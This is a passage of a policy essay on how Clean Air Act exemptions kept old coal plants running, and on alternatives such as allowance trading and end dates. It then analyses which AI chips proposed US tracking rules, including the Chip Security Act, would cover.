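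The court gave an example of how an owner might exploit this. Suppose the threshold is 40 tons of a pollutant, and a plant makes one change that adds 30 tons, another that adds 60 and a third that removes 25. Under the old method, the 60-ton change would go to the second step, where the plant's net increase of 65 tons would exceed the threshold. If the owner can treat the 60-ton increase and the 25-ton reduction as one project, that project adds only 35 tons. The 30-ton change is also below the threshold, so neither needs a permit.

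The judges thought EPA could limit such bundling through its existing rules, since the changes have to belong to the same project. They were less comfortable with counting emissions reductions that come long after the increase. The Tennessee Valley Authority had avoided a permit for two new gas turbines at its Cumberland coal plant by counting future reductions, so the old and new units could run at the same time for a while. The court did not decide whether particular projects of this kind are lawful.

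The environmental groups argued that "any physical change" must include a project with offsetting reductions, relying partly on the word "any", which had defeated the 20 percent rule. The judges answered that a change counts as a modification only if it increases emissions. The 2006 decision against the 20 percent rule had concerned projects that did increase them.

Another EPA proposal, *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026), would let owners build parts that emit nothing, such as concrete pads and some buildings, before they have a permit. In 1996 EPA defended the stricter policy by arguing that companies with "equity in the ground" would pressure regulators to approve their permits. The comment period for the proposal ended on June 29, 2026. After the July ruling, *Good News on New Source Review*, an article by the environmental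 consulting firm ALL4, reported that a final rule was still on EPA's list of planned actions.

This proposal would shorten the wait for a new plant, which would make replacing an old one slightly more attractive. The other changes, on forecasts, idle plants and offsetting reductions, mostly make it easier to keep an old plant without adding controls.

EPA has also relaxed the New Source Performance Standards for rebuilt plants. On September 14, 2026, it repealed most of its 2024 limits on greenhouse gases from power plants (EPA 2026). The repealed limits include a standard, based on carbon capture, for existing coal-fired units that undergo a large modification.

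Owners who misjudge the rule can still face heavy penalties. In February 2026 a federal court in Michigan ordered DTE Energy and three subsidiaries to pay $100 million and apply for New Source Review permits because their EES Coke plant near Detroit had emitted too much sulfur dioxide. DTE has appealed.

### Why owners may avoid useful upgrades

The modification rule works by making some improvements to old plants risky, even though an improvement can benefit the public as well as the owner.

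In 2000 Detroit Edison, a DTE company, wanted to replace failing turbine blades at one of its plants with a newer design called a dense pack. The new blades would have produced more electricity from the same steam and broken down less often. An EPA regional administrator ruled that this was a major modification. To avoid the new-source requirements, the company agreed not to run the plant more than it had before, and so gave up part of the benefit.

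An efficiency upgrade can count as a modification even if it lowers the plant's emissions per MWh. Suppose better blades let the 500-megawatt plant burn 4 percent less coal for the same electricity. Its emissions fall from 5 tons an hour to 4.8, which saves 1,000 tons over 5,000 hours. But the plant is now cheaper to run, so the utility will probably use it more. If it runs another 217 hours a year, its annual emissions will be more than 40 tons above the old level. Total pollution could still fall if the extra electricity replaces power from a dirtier plant, but the test covers only the modified plant's emissions.

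The owner's decision can be written as a simple inequality. Let *B* be the profit from the upgrade after paying for it, *V* the value of the exemption, and *p* the chance that regulators or a court will treat the work as a modification. Ignoring penalties, an owner who would lose the exemption in that case should go ahead only if

*B* > *pV*.

In the earlier example, the exemption was worth just under $200 million to a 500-megawatt plant in year 24. Even a 10 percent risk of losing it would rule out any upgrade worth less than about $20 million. Because "routine" is vague, an owner may give up work that a court would have allowed.

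The same reasoning applies to any exemption that ends when its holder does a particular thing. The holder will do less of it, or do it in a way that escapes notice, especially when the exemption is valuable. Bushnell and Wolfram note that when a major renovation would bring an old house under the current building code, some homeowners hire unlicensed contractors or keep just enough of the old structure to stay exempt. A chip-tracking rule that took effect when an exempt chip changed hands would give owners a similar reason to avoid or conceal sales.

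Discouraging repairs can also shorten a plant's life, which is part of what Congress wanted. If skipping major repairs made the running cost in the earlier example rise by 80 cents per MWh each year instead of 50, the exemption would delay replacement by 10 years instead of 16. But the plant burns more coal per MWh in the meantime. Whether the modification rule reduces pollution therefore depends on which repairs owners skip and how much sooner they close the plant as a result.

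### Evidence on investment

List, Millimet and McHone (2004) studied manufacturing plants in New York State from 1980 to 1990. They expected owners to be more reluctant to modify plants in nonattainment areas, where stricter requirements make losing an exemption more costly. Bushnell and Wolfram report that the study found this pattern but little effect on plant closures. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because areas with dirty air may differ from others in ways that also affect investment, such as how fast their industry is declining.

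The same comparison would work poorly for coal plants. In a 2001 study for EPA, the consulting firm ICF estimated that meeting the new-source rules at a new coal boiler would cost $7.30 to $9.80 per MWh in an area with clean air and $8.40 to $9.80 in a nonattainment area. Most of the cost was for the scrubber, which a new boiler needed in either area.

Bushnell and Wolfram therefore compared plants with and without scrubbers. An old plant that already had one had much less to lose if EPA decided that its owner had modified it, so the two groups should have responded differently when EPA became stricter in the late 1990s. In their 2006 draft, they found some evidence that owners cut capital spending more at plants without scrubbers. They found little sign of a change in spending on operations and maintenance, and no sign that these plants became less fuel-efficient than the others. In the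 version they published in 2012, *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, they also concluded that the risk of enforcement had reduced capital spending.

This supports only part of the industry's case. The National Coal Council had called New Source Review "the greatest current barrier to increased efficiency at existing units", and EPA concluded in 2002 that the program discouraged some efficiency projects. If the barrier had been large, the plants at risk would probably have fallen behind in efficiency. They may not have had time to, since a turbine that misses one overhaul doesn't become inefficient at once. Owners may also have mostly given up projects meant to increase reliability or output rather than efficiency. Many states were opening their electricity markets to competition in the same years, which gave owners other reasons to cut spending, but that would bias the result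 only if it affected plants without scrubbers more than plants with them.

The 2006 draft also found that plants in strictly regulated areas were more likely to retire than plants elsewhere, which seems to contradict the old-plant effect. But they were much less likely to retire if the surrounding areas were also strictly regulated. Bushnell and Wolfram suggest that the exemption is worth less to an owner who can build the replacement in a lightly regulated county nearby. This may also help explain why List and colleagues found so little effect on closures when they compared areas only by each area's own air quality.

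### Evidence on emissions and share prices

The threat of a lawsuit can also make owners reduce pollution. Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2009), in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, examined how power companies responded to the 1999 campaign in which EPA sued the owners of 46 plants. They estimated each plant's chance of being named in a lawsuit, which was higher for plants that had emitted more and invested more in the past, and then compared emissions just before the suits. Emissions fell by about 10 percent where the estimated risk was one standard deviation higher.

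Owners could have done this quickly by buying cleaner coal or running the plants less, without changing the equipment. The result fits the theory, because an owner who can't undo a past modification can still try to look like a less attractive target. The national cap on sulfur dioxide could also explain the result. It tightened and covered many more plants from 2000, which gave large emitters a reason to prepare to emit less at about the same time.

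Lange and Linn estimate that the average boiler was worth $38 million more under Bush than under Gore, which shows how much investors thought the modification rule depended on who enforced it. At the $830 per kilowatt that Bumpers quoted, a scrubber for the average exempt boiler of 251 megawatts would cost about $208 million. If the only benefit of a Bush presidency were a lower chance of having to install a scrubber, $38 million would correspond to a fall of about 18 percentage points in that chance. This is a rough guide, because the two figures come from different years and the two studies covered different boilers.

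Upgrades to a power plant can last for decades, much longer than EPA's recent policies have. The agency stopped questioning owners' forecasts in 2017, resumed in 2022 and stopped again in 2025. An owner who relies on the current policy still risks a lawsuit under a later administration, as happened to the companies sued in 1999 over work done in the 1980s.

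## Arguments for sparing old plants, and alternatives to a permanent exemption

Congress relied on the modification rule to end the exemption one plant at a time, and owners and EPA still disagree about what the rule covers. Few people think Congress should have held old plants to the new-plant standard from the start, a point Revesz made in the 2016 discussion. The disagreement is about how much relief owners needed and whether Congress could have given it without rewarding them for keeping old plants open.

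### Retrofits cost more than built-in controls

Adding a scrubber to an old plant costs more than including one in a new plant, because the owner has to fit it into a site designed without it. Hsu (2006) gives this as one of the original reasons for the 1977 exemption. The owner of an old plant also has fewer years left to recover the cost. Ignoring interest, the scrubber in the earlier example adds about $8 per MWh if the owner can spread its price over ten years, but about $16 if the plant has only five years left. Bumpers thought nobody could justify such an expense for an inefficient 40-year-old plant of less than 250 megawatts.

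This supports an exemption only if a scrubber does no more good on an old plant than on a new one. In the example it does more, because the old plant is dirtier. A scrubber on the new plant costs $8 per MWh and removes 10 pounds of sulfur dioxide, or $1,600 a ton. A retrofit on the old plant costs $12 per MWh but removes 16.7 pounds, so it costs less per ton, about $1,440. For a plant with five years left, though, even a scrubber at the new-plant price would cost nearly $2,000 a ton.

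The retrofit argument therefore holds for some old plants but not others. As Lienke suggested, Congress could have set a looser standard for old plants and tightened it over time. In the example, if compliance cost new plants $8 per MWh and old plants $5, replacement would be delayed by six years instead of 16.

Revesz thought regulators and scholars had made the gap between the rules for new and old plants wider than necessary by first looking for the best standard for new plants and then asking what relief old ones should get. A very strict standard for new plants makes generous relief for old ones look reasonable, and the two together discourage companies from replacing old plants. He argued for choosing the standard and the relief at the same time.

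### Permits that cover old and new plants

With tradable permits, regulators don't have to decide which old plants can afford a retrofit. Congress adopted such permits for sulfur dioxide in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which created the Acid Rain Program. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) describes the program's design and results.

The program aimed to cut annual emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. From 1995 it covered the 263 dirtiest coal-fired units, and from 2000 it capped the combined emissions of about 3,200 units, nearly every fossil-fuel unit in the continental United States, at 8.95 million tons a year. The government issued allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. Owners could sell spare allowances or save them for later, and those who had too few could install a scrubber, buy cleaner coal, run the plant less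 or buy allowances from someone else. Anyone who emitted more than their allowances covered paid a fine of $2,000 for each excess ton, and because continuous monitors measured the emissions, nearly everyone complied.

Allowance trading suits the problem of retrofits well. The owner of a large plant with decades left can install a scrubber and sell the spare allowances to the owner of a small plant that will close in five years. Neither owner has to persuade a regulator that their plant deserves special treatment.

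Power plants' emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, although coal plants generated 25 percent more electricity. Schmalensee and Stavins reviewed studies that estimated cost savings of 15 to 90 percent compared with rules that would have told owners how to cut emissions. Annual costs were between $0.5 billion and $2 billion. Estimates of the annual benefits range from $59 billion to $116 billion, nearly all from reductions in fine-particle pollution, although Congress's aim was to reduce acid rain.

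The program was only partly responsible for the low cost. Railway deregulation in the late 1970s and early 1980s had made it much cheaper to ship low-sulfur coal from Wyoming and Montana to plants in the Midwest, and owners were already finding this coal more attractive before the program began. The allowances were also a less secure asset than they seemed, because court decisions and the rules that followed them later caused the market to collapse.

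### Why free allowances didn't reward owners for staying open

The government gave power plants the allowances for free. An auction would have raised money that could have replaced other taxes, but utilities and their customers' representatives would have fought it, and free allowances helped win political support. The allowances were another valuable favor to owners of old plants, but unlike the exemption, they gave owners little reason to keep a plant open, because owners kept receiving them after closing it.

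The 500-megawatt plant from the earlier example emits 25,000 tons a year. Suppose its owner receives 15,000 free allowances a year and the market price is $200 each. If the plant runs, the owner uses all 15,000 and buys another 10,000 for $2 million. If it closes, the owner sells all 15,000 for $3 million. Closing therefore leaves the owner $5 million a year better off in allowances. The difference would also be $5 million with no free allowances, because closing would save the cost of buying 25,000, or with 25,000 free ones, because the owner could sell them all. The number of free allowances affects the owner's wealth but not the decision to close.

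The exemption does affect that decision, because the owner loses it when the plant closes.

Free allowances would also have kept plants open if owners had lost them when they closed a plant. Closing the plant would then save $5 million, but the owner would give up $3 million of that. The table applies each version to the worked example, in which the owner replaces the plant in year 24 if there is no rule and in year 40 if only new plants need scrubbers. It assumes that new plants receive no free allowances. At both prices, buying allowances is cheaper than installing a scrubber that the law doesn't require.

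| Policy | Replacement at $200 a ton | Replacement at $800 a ton |
|---|---|---|
| Owner keeps free allowances after closing | Year 22 | Year 18 |
| Owner loses free allowances on closing | Year 25 | Year 27 |
| Owner keeps them, but new plants still need scrubbers | Year 36 | Year 26 |

Owners who keep their emission allowances after closing an old plant replace it sooner than they would with no rule, because a new plant uses fewer allowances. If closing the plant means losing the allowances, owners replace it later than they would with no rule, and a higher allowance price lengthens the delay.

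The last row is closest to the actual law, because the program kept the scrubber requirement for new plants. The lower price is also more realistic, because cutting 10 million tons at an annual cost of $0.5 billion to $2 billion works out to $50 to $200 a ton. At $200, the allowances remove only about four of the 16 years of delay. This may be why Bialek and colleagues still found exempt boilers running longer hours more than a decade after the program began. A permit system that also replaced the scrubber requirement would have reduced the old-plant effect much more.

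### Owners relied on the old rules

The fairness argument is that the owners of old plants had broken no rule and had invested large sums under the law of the time. A sudden change would frustrate their expectations and make others wary of investing. Hsu reports the view, held in 1977, that democratic governments shouldn't change the rules in the middle of the game.

*On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell 2007) gives an economic version of this argument. An exemption can be the better policy when someone who has already spent money to comply with an old rule may have to pay again to meet a new one, while the public gains only the new rule's added benefit over the old. The argument works fairly well for a plant begun in 1975 whose owner had met the 1971 limit by buying low-sulfur coal. A scrubber there would have removed less pollution than at a plant without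 controls, for much the same price. The argument is weak for a plant from the 1950s that had never had to meet a federal limit.

Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar at Harvard, made the best-known economic case against such relief in a 1986 article on legal transitions. He argued that the risk of legal change is much like any other business risk. Nobody compensates the owner of a coal plant when gas becomes cheap. An owner who expects protection from new laws also has no reason to prepare for them.

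Suppose a plant's builder could spend $5 million to leave room for a scrubber, and that this would save $60 million if a later law required one. If there is a 20 percent chance of such a law, the expected saving is $12 million, so the space is worth paying for. A builder who expects to be exempt has no reason to leave the space. Any later retrofit will then cost more, and the high cost will become an argument for the exemption.

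Kaplow's argument is weaker where owners couldn't have seen the change coming. In *Struggling for Context*, an article on Revesz and Lienke's book, the legal scholar Oren (2016) says nobody could have foreseen the scrubber requirement even in 1970, when the industry still regarded scrubbers as infeasible. Builders in the 1950s had even less chance to prepare. But owners had some warning by 1967, when the Johnson administration proposed national emission standards for both new and existing plants.

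The stronger reply to the fairness argument is that an owner's reasonable expectations last only so long. An owner who built a plant in 1965 and expected it to last 30 years could reasonably ask for protection until 1995, but not in 2015, and still less for parts bought long after the law had changed. Nash and Revesz conclude that an exemption without significant limits creates bad incentives and that fairness can't justify it. Huber (2019) considers the exemption of coal plants one of the worst mistakes in environmental policy and the most notorious case of overly generous relief.

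Revesz suggested two ways to limit the exemption to what owners had relied on. Congress could have exempted each plant for the useful life it was expected to have when the law passed, or tied the exemption to the period over which the owner depreciated it. Either would have protected the original investment without making it profitable to extend the plant's life.

The government could also apply the standard to every plant and pay the owners of old ones a fixed sum for their loss. In the worked example, the exemption is worth $64 in year 24 for each MWh of the plant's yearly output. An owner paid that sum instead would be no worse off and would replace the plant that year rather than in year 40. Each $64 would prevent 18 pounds of sulfur dioxide emissions a year for 16 years, or 288 pounds in total, at roughly $440 a ton. By comparison, the benefits of the Acid Rain Program come to at least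 $5,900 a ton, assuming it achieved its full 10-million-ton reduction target.

The payment has to be the same whether the plant runs or closes, or it will encourage owners to keep old plants running, as the exemption does. Taxpayers also have to pay for it, and owners have an incentive to exaggerate their losses. Kaplow's objection applies to compensation as well, since an owner who expects a check has no more reason to prepare than one who expects an exemption. A time limit on the exemption costs the treasury nothing and gives owners more reason to prepare, because it protects them less completely.

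### Old plants would soon close anyway

Many people in Congress expected the old plants to be gone by the late 1990s, so fighting over controls for them seemed pointless. That expectation was more reasonable in 1970 than it looks now. Oren points out that coal had been losing markets since the Second World War, some utilities had switched to oil because it was cheaper, and others were planning nuclear plants. Ohio, Indiana and Missouri had also written ambitious plans to cut emissions from existing power plants.

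After the 1973 oil embargo, Congress tried to move power plants from oil back to coal, and many states gave up their plans. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 helped to end the shift to nuclear power, though EPA still assumed that year that nuclear capacity would more than double between 1985 and 1995.

But even with a sensible forecast, the argument works only if the exemption has no effect on when plants close, which is very hard to believe when replacements need expensive scrubbers. Oren criticizes much of Revesz and Lienke's account but thinks they are "almost certainly right" that the exemption kept the plants running longer.

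A fixed end date would have addressed the concern with little downside. If Congress had ended the exemption after 20 years, an owner who planned to close a plant within that time would have lost nothing. The date would have mattered only if the plant stayed open longer than predicted, which is when the public needed protection. An owner who objects strongly to an end date well past the plant's expected closure probably doesn't expect to close it by then.

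Choosing the date is hard, because owners pay for retrofits on plants with little life left if it comes too early, and it has no effect if it comes too late. The 1972 Clean Water Act instead tightened the rules for existing factories in steps. They first had to adopt the "best practicable technology" and, seven years later, the "best available technology", which was much closer to the standard for new factories. Lienke thinks this worked very well. In October 1998, Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont introduced a bill that would have made existing coal units meet New Source Review standards within ten years, but Congress didn't pass it.

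### A deadline in practice

An end date changes an owner's plans only if the owner believes it will hold. This was recently tested under the federal mercury standards, when existing plants already had a compliance deadline.

In May 2024, EPA tightened the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, which it had first issued in 2012, and gave plants until July 8, 2027 to comply. *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* (Hart-Curran, 2026) describes three changes. EPA lowered the particle limit it uses to control metals such as arsenic and lead, required continuous monitoring of those particles, and held plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal, to the same mercury limit as other coal plants. By EPA's count, 93 percent of the industry already met the new particle limit, so that limit targeted a small number of plants with outdated or poorly performing controls.

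In March 2025, the Trump administration invited companies to email requests for exemptions from this and other air pollution rules. Olalde (2026), in *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation’s Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules*, counted more than 180 facilities of various kinds that received two-year exemptions. EPA told the reporter that its air quality experts had played no meaningful role in choosing them.

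President Trump signed the first proclamation for coal plants on April 8, 2025. It moved their deadline to July 8, 2029 and left them under the 2012 standards until then. The Clean Air Act allows this if the technology to comply isn't available and the exemption serves national security. The president declared that both were true (Federal Register's *Regulatory Relief for Certain Stationary Sources To Promote American Energy* (2025)). The claim about technology is hard to reconcile with the 93 percent figure. It is more plausible for lignite plants, since EPA later argued that the mercury content of lignite varies too much for all of them to meet the 2024 limit.

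The proclamation covered 68 plants, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*. The American Public Power Association reports that a second proclamation in July 2025 added three facilities.

EPA then finalised the repeal of the 2024 changes on February 19, 2026 (EPA 2026), and the repeal took effect on April 27 (FedCenter 2026). Some plants had already received a two-year delay, but the repeal permanently relieved all plants of the 2024 requirements, more than a year before any had to comply. The 2012 standards are back in force, with minor technical changes.

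EPA also had arguments for the repeal that didn't depend on the date. The particle limit cost a lot per pound of metal removed, and the agency had put the highest remaining cancer risk from these metals at 0.3 in a million. In 2024, EPA estimated costs of $790 million over ten years and $390 million in benefits that it could express in dollars. It also expected significant benefits from lower mercury that it couldn't express in dollars. It now expects the repeal to save $670 million and to raise mercury emissions in 2030 by 1,422 pounds, or 23 percent. Hart-Curran notes that this time EPA put no dollar value on the harm to health.

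About two dozen health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit on March 30, 2026 (Borst (2026), in *EPA faces lawsuit over power plant rollback*). A group of states has also sued, along with Chicago, New York City and Harris County in Texas, according to Smart Cities Dive. The judge in an earlier lawsuit over the first proclamation put that case on hold in September 2025 while EPA worked on the repeal, and the government now argues that the repeal has made the case moot (Mealey's' *EPA Repeals Air Emissions Rule; Suit Challenging Exemption Proclamation In Limbo* (2026)). By late July 2026, the court still hadn't ruled on whether the exemptions were lawful.

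Environmental groups told that court in October 2025 that the exemptions had led coal plants to halt investment in pollution controls and put off work toward compliance (NRDC 2025). This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, but it is what one would expect from owners who learned of a reprieve 27 months before a deadline. An analysis by the Natural Resources Defense Council, one of the groups suing, provides much weaker evidence. It found that sulfur dioxide from coal plants rose 18 percent in 2025, and almost twice as much at exempted plants as at others, according to Common Dreams. But the exemptions don't begin until July 2027, and the 2024 changes set no new limit on sulfur dioxide. Exempted plants may have run more as demand for electricity grew.

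Even a modest chance of a reprieve can change an owner's plans. Suppose a $30 million repair would earn $5 million a year for ten years, but a deadline in four years would force the plant to close. The owner would lose $10 million on the repair if the deadline held and gain $20 million if it didn't, so the repair is worth making if the chance of a reprieve is more than one in three. Having made the repair, the owner has another reason to lobby for a reprieve.

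Politics can also delay a closing date chosen by the plant's owner. On September 11, 2026, a federal court ruled that the Energy Department had exceeded its authority when it forced the 64-year-old J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan to stay open (PBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026)). The ruling came more than 15 months after the plant's planned retirement.

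End dates can still be useful despite these cases. The 2024 deadline was in an agency rule, which the next administration could repeal without Congress, and the Act let the president grant exemptions. A date written into the statute, with no power to waive it, would be harder to change. Later Congresses could still change it, and owners would have years to lobby them.

### No law would have passed otherwise

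The political argument is that Congress could not have passed the Clean Air Act without sparing old plants. Bumpers said it would have been "politically impossible" in 1970 to make every major source install controls quickly, and that doing so might have cost billions or even trillions of dollars. The exemption also had broad appeal because, as Stavins explained in an article for Grist, strict rules for new plants protect existing companies from competition, give environmentalists a visible sign of progress, and let legislators place most of the burden on factories not yet built.

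Revesz and Lienke call the exemption the Act's "tragic flaw" and attribute it to a mistake that Senator Muskie and his colleagues made in ignorance, not in bad faith. They doubt that the exemption was politically necessary, mainly because the Clean Water Act, which Congress passed only two years later, did set national standards for existing factories. Lienke asked why the same would not have been possible for air.

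Oren gives several reasons why the comparison between the water and air laws may fail. When Congress wrote the water law, the federal government was already running a permit program for existing polluters, which the Supreme Court's reading of an 1899 law had in effect made necessary. An approach based on water quality had also failed. For air, Muskie still had good reason to think that states could make old plants clean up by enforcing air quality standards.

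The committee chairs were also unlikely to accept controls that threatened coal mining. Senator Jennings Randolph, who chaired the full committee above Muskie's subcommittee, and Representative Harley Staggers, who chaired the House committee, were both from West Virginia. Muskie needed Republican votes as well.

Oren also doubts that Congress spared old plants mainly to save their owners money. The Nixon administration supported national standards for new plants because it feared that companies would otherwise build in places with clean air and lax rules. It also feared that cities with dirty air would then resist strict limits to avoid losing industry. These concerns didn't apply to existing plants, because they couldn't easily move.

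This is a good defense of what Congress did in 1970, but it is much less convincing for 1977, when Congress required a percentage reduction in emissions that made scrubbers unavoidable on new plants. The 1970 Act had passed without that requirement, which Oren traces to the House, where it was a way to placate producers of high-sulfur coal.

Even if a concession was necessary, it didn't have to be a permanent exemption. In 1990 Congress covered the old plants and won support with free allowances and money instead. William Rosenberg, who ran EPA's air office at the time, recalled in the discussion with Revesz and colleagues that Senator Byrd offered to release coal-state votes in return for a $5 billion program to develop cleaner ways of using coal, and that the White House agreed.

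Rosenberg took this as evidence that the original approach had worked. He said that the Act had been a great success apart from carbon dioxide, and that Congress and EPA could add rules for old plants as needed. Lienke agreed that the Act had saved hundreds of thousands of lives but objected to the wait. EPA expected its rule on pollution that crosses state lines to prevent about 13,000 early deaths a year. The rule took effect only in 2015, and an earlier one would have prevented some such deaths before then.

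A national standard for old plants might not have come much sooner, even if Congress had ordered one in 1970. Oren gives the example of power plants' cooling-water intakes, which kill fish and other animals. In 1972 Congress told EPA to require the best available technology for the intakes, with no exemption for existing plants, but EPA didn't set the standards until 2004.

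## Which AI chips the tracking rules reach and which they miss

The coal plants that Congress exempted in 1970 stood at known addresses, but a government that wants to regulate AI chips already in use has to find them first. The chips fit in a crate, and their owners can resell them or rent them out across borders.

Three recent US measures deal with part of this problem, but none covers the whole installed base, meaning all the AI chips already delivered and still usable. The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to put into the annual defense bill, would require tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. A Department of Commerce rule, in force since November 19, covers foreign data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. On November 30, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that it would require some foreign customers to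 use its tracking software.

### Why the US government wants to know where chips are

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 to make it harder for Chinese companies to develop the most capable AI models. An export license records where a chip is supposed to go, but not whether a reseller later sends it somewhere else. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every chip that leaves the country "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

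Supporters also present tracking as a way to sell more chips. The *Chip Security Act* that Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced in May 2025 lists among its aims allowing partner countries to receive "streamlined and larger shipments". If Commerce could check that a chip was still in Malaysia, it would have less reason to refuse the sale.

A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A chip can sit in the Malaysian data center named on its license while a company in China rents it over the internet. Commerce therefore wrote a separate rule on remote access.

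### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. An inspector can visit the data center and read serial numbers. The electronic method verifies the chip's identity and measures how long the chip takes to reply.

The proof of identity is called attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip and keeps a matching public key. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the server checks the signature against the public key. Nobody can reuse an old signature, because the number is different each time. Another machine can't produce the signature without the secret key.

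The server also times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip's distance *d* from the server satisfies

*d* ≤ *v*(*t* − *p*)/2,

where *v* is the speed of the signal, *t* is the time until the reply arrives and *p* is the time the chip spends signing. If the server doesn't know *p*, it can use zero, which gives a looser limit but a safe one. Each millisecond of waiting then adds 100 kilometers to the possible distance.

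Suppose an owner says a chip is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and a server in Singapore gets a signed reply from it in 3 milliseconds. If the signal travels over fiber, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even with a radio link, which can carry signals about 50% faster than fiber, the chip couldn't be in China.

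A reply that took 40 milliseconds would prove much less, because the chip could be in Shenzhen or on a slow network in Johor. A reply that slow would only justify a closer look. A fast reply clears the owner, because an owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows.

The method needs trusted servers fairly near the chips, and it works poorly close to a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so a chip that replies to a server in Hanoi in 3 milliseconds could be in either country. A chip can't reply if its owner has disconnected it from the internet, and anyone who managed to copy a chip's secret key could answer for it from elsewhere.

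The industry has given conflicting answers about whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the same requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, and its representatives put nothing in writing. Two weeks later, the company decided to require tracking software from some customers, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

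### The size of the installed base

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used to train large models in 2023 and 2024. Epoch also estimated that the total was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would have reached the equivalent of about 45 million H100s by December 2026. The number of physical chips is probably lower, since one of Nvidia's newer chips does the work of two or more H100s.

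About 75 percent of the computing power in Epoch's 2025 catalogue of AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15 percent was in China, although the catalogue covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total. If those shares hold for all chips, about 11 million of the 45 million H100-equivalents are outside the United States, and fewer than 5 million are outside both countries. On these rough figures, a rule for exported chips leaves out most of the installed base.

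### Three versions of the Chip Security Act

Huizenga's bill changed a good deal between May 2025 and June 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a new version in March 2026, and Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 28, offered a further revision for the House defense bill. The table compares the main duty in each version. The March wording comes from Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

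| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for Commerce to impose the duty | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What a chip must have | Location verification | A mechanism that shows whether someone has illegally diverted it | The same |
| When it must have it | Before export, reexport or in-country transfer | No time given | No time given |
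| How far the duty goes | Feasible techniques | "to the maximum extent practicable" | As far as Commerce's own recommendations support |

In export law, a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country.

The later versions no longer require electronic location checks on every chip. Under the June amendment, Commerce can instead accept periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, timed replies to a trusted server, or periodic statements from a company that all its chips are accounted for. The amendment calls these statements attestations, but they are paperwork and don't involve a chip's secret key. The statements must normally come from a US-headquartered company that keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. That would suit an American cloud company with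 data centers abroad. A foreign buyer would more likely face audits or timed replies, unless Commerce found its statements reliable.

Rehman objects that "periodic" audits don't have to be unannounced, so a company could move chips into or out of a building before the inspectors came. Nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits for this reason. Rehman says they have no legal experience, but the objection doesn't require any. The June amendment still uses the word "periodic".

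The amendment also gives Commerce much more room to choose how strict to be. Within 210 days of enactment, the department would report to Congress on which mechanisms it recommends, and the duty would cover only what it recommended. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. After giving Congress 30 days' notice, it could also waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they unduly burden American competitiveness.

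Moving the deadline from 180 days to one year could leave many more chips untracked. If the installed base keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow 1.8-fold in 180 days and 3.3-fold in a year. With the one-year deadline, chips delivered after Congress passed the law would provide about 70 percent of the computing power that predates the duty, compared with about 44 percent under the original deadline. Much of that computing power would be in the United States and outside the duty anyway, and growth may slow. Still, the delay could create a larger untracked stock abroad than exists today. Commerce could prevent some of this by acting early because, as Rehman points out, the deadlines are upper limits.

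### What the amendment leaves out

The June amendment covers chips that a company designed or marketed for data centers. It leaves out gaming chips, ordinary processors and network switches. Among other limits, it may not be read as directing Commerce to apply the requirements to chips in the United States or to mandate location checks that need physical changes to a chip's hardware. The May 2025 bill had neither of these two limits, though its main duty also applied only to chips going to or changing hands in a foreign country.

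The amendment doesn't direct Commerce to require hardware security mechanisms, but it doesn't forbid Commerce from doing so. Its definition of a security mechanism still includes hardware, so a future administration might argue that it could choose a hardware requirement. That argument would be weak, because the duty is limited to techniques that are feasible when the law passes. The question hardly matters for chips in the United States, since nothing in the section gives Commerce the power to impose the duty on them.

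The hardware clause makes a practical allowance for chips already abroad. An owner can update software or admit an inspector, but nobody will rebuild a finished chip. Without the clause, Commerce might have chosen a mechanism that could only be built into future chips, which would have left every older chip outside the system when it was resold.

### Whether a chip that stays put is exempt

Lawyers could argue in two ways about how the June amendment would apply to a Malaysian company that bought 1,000 H100s in 2024, before any tracking law, and still uses them for the same purpose.

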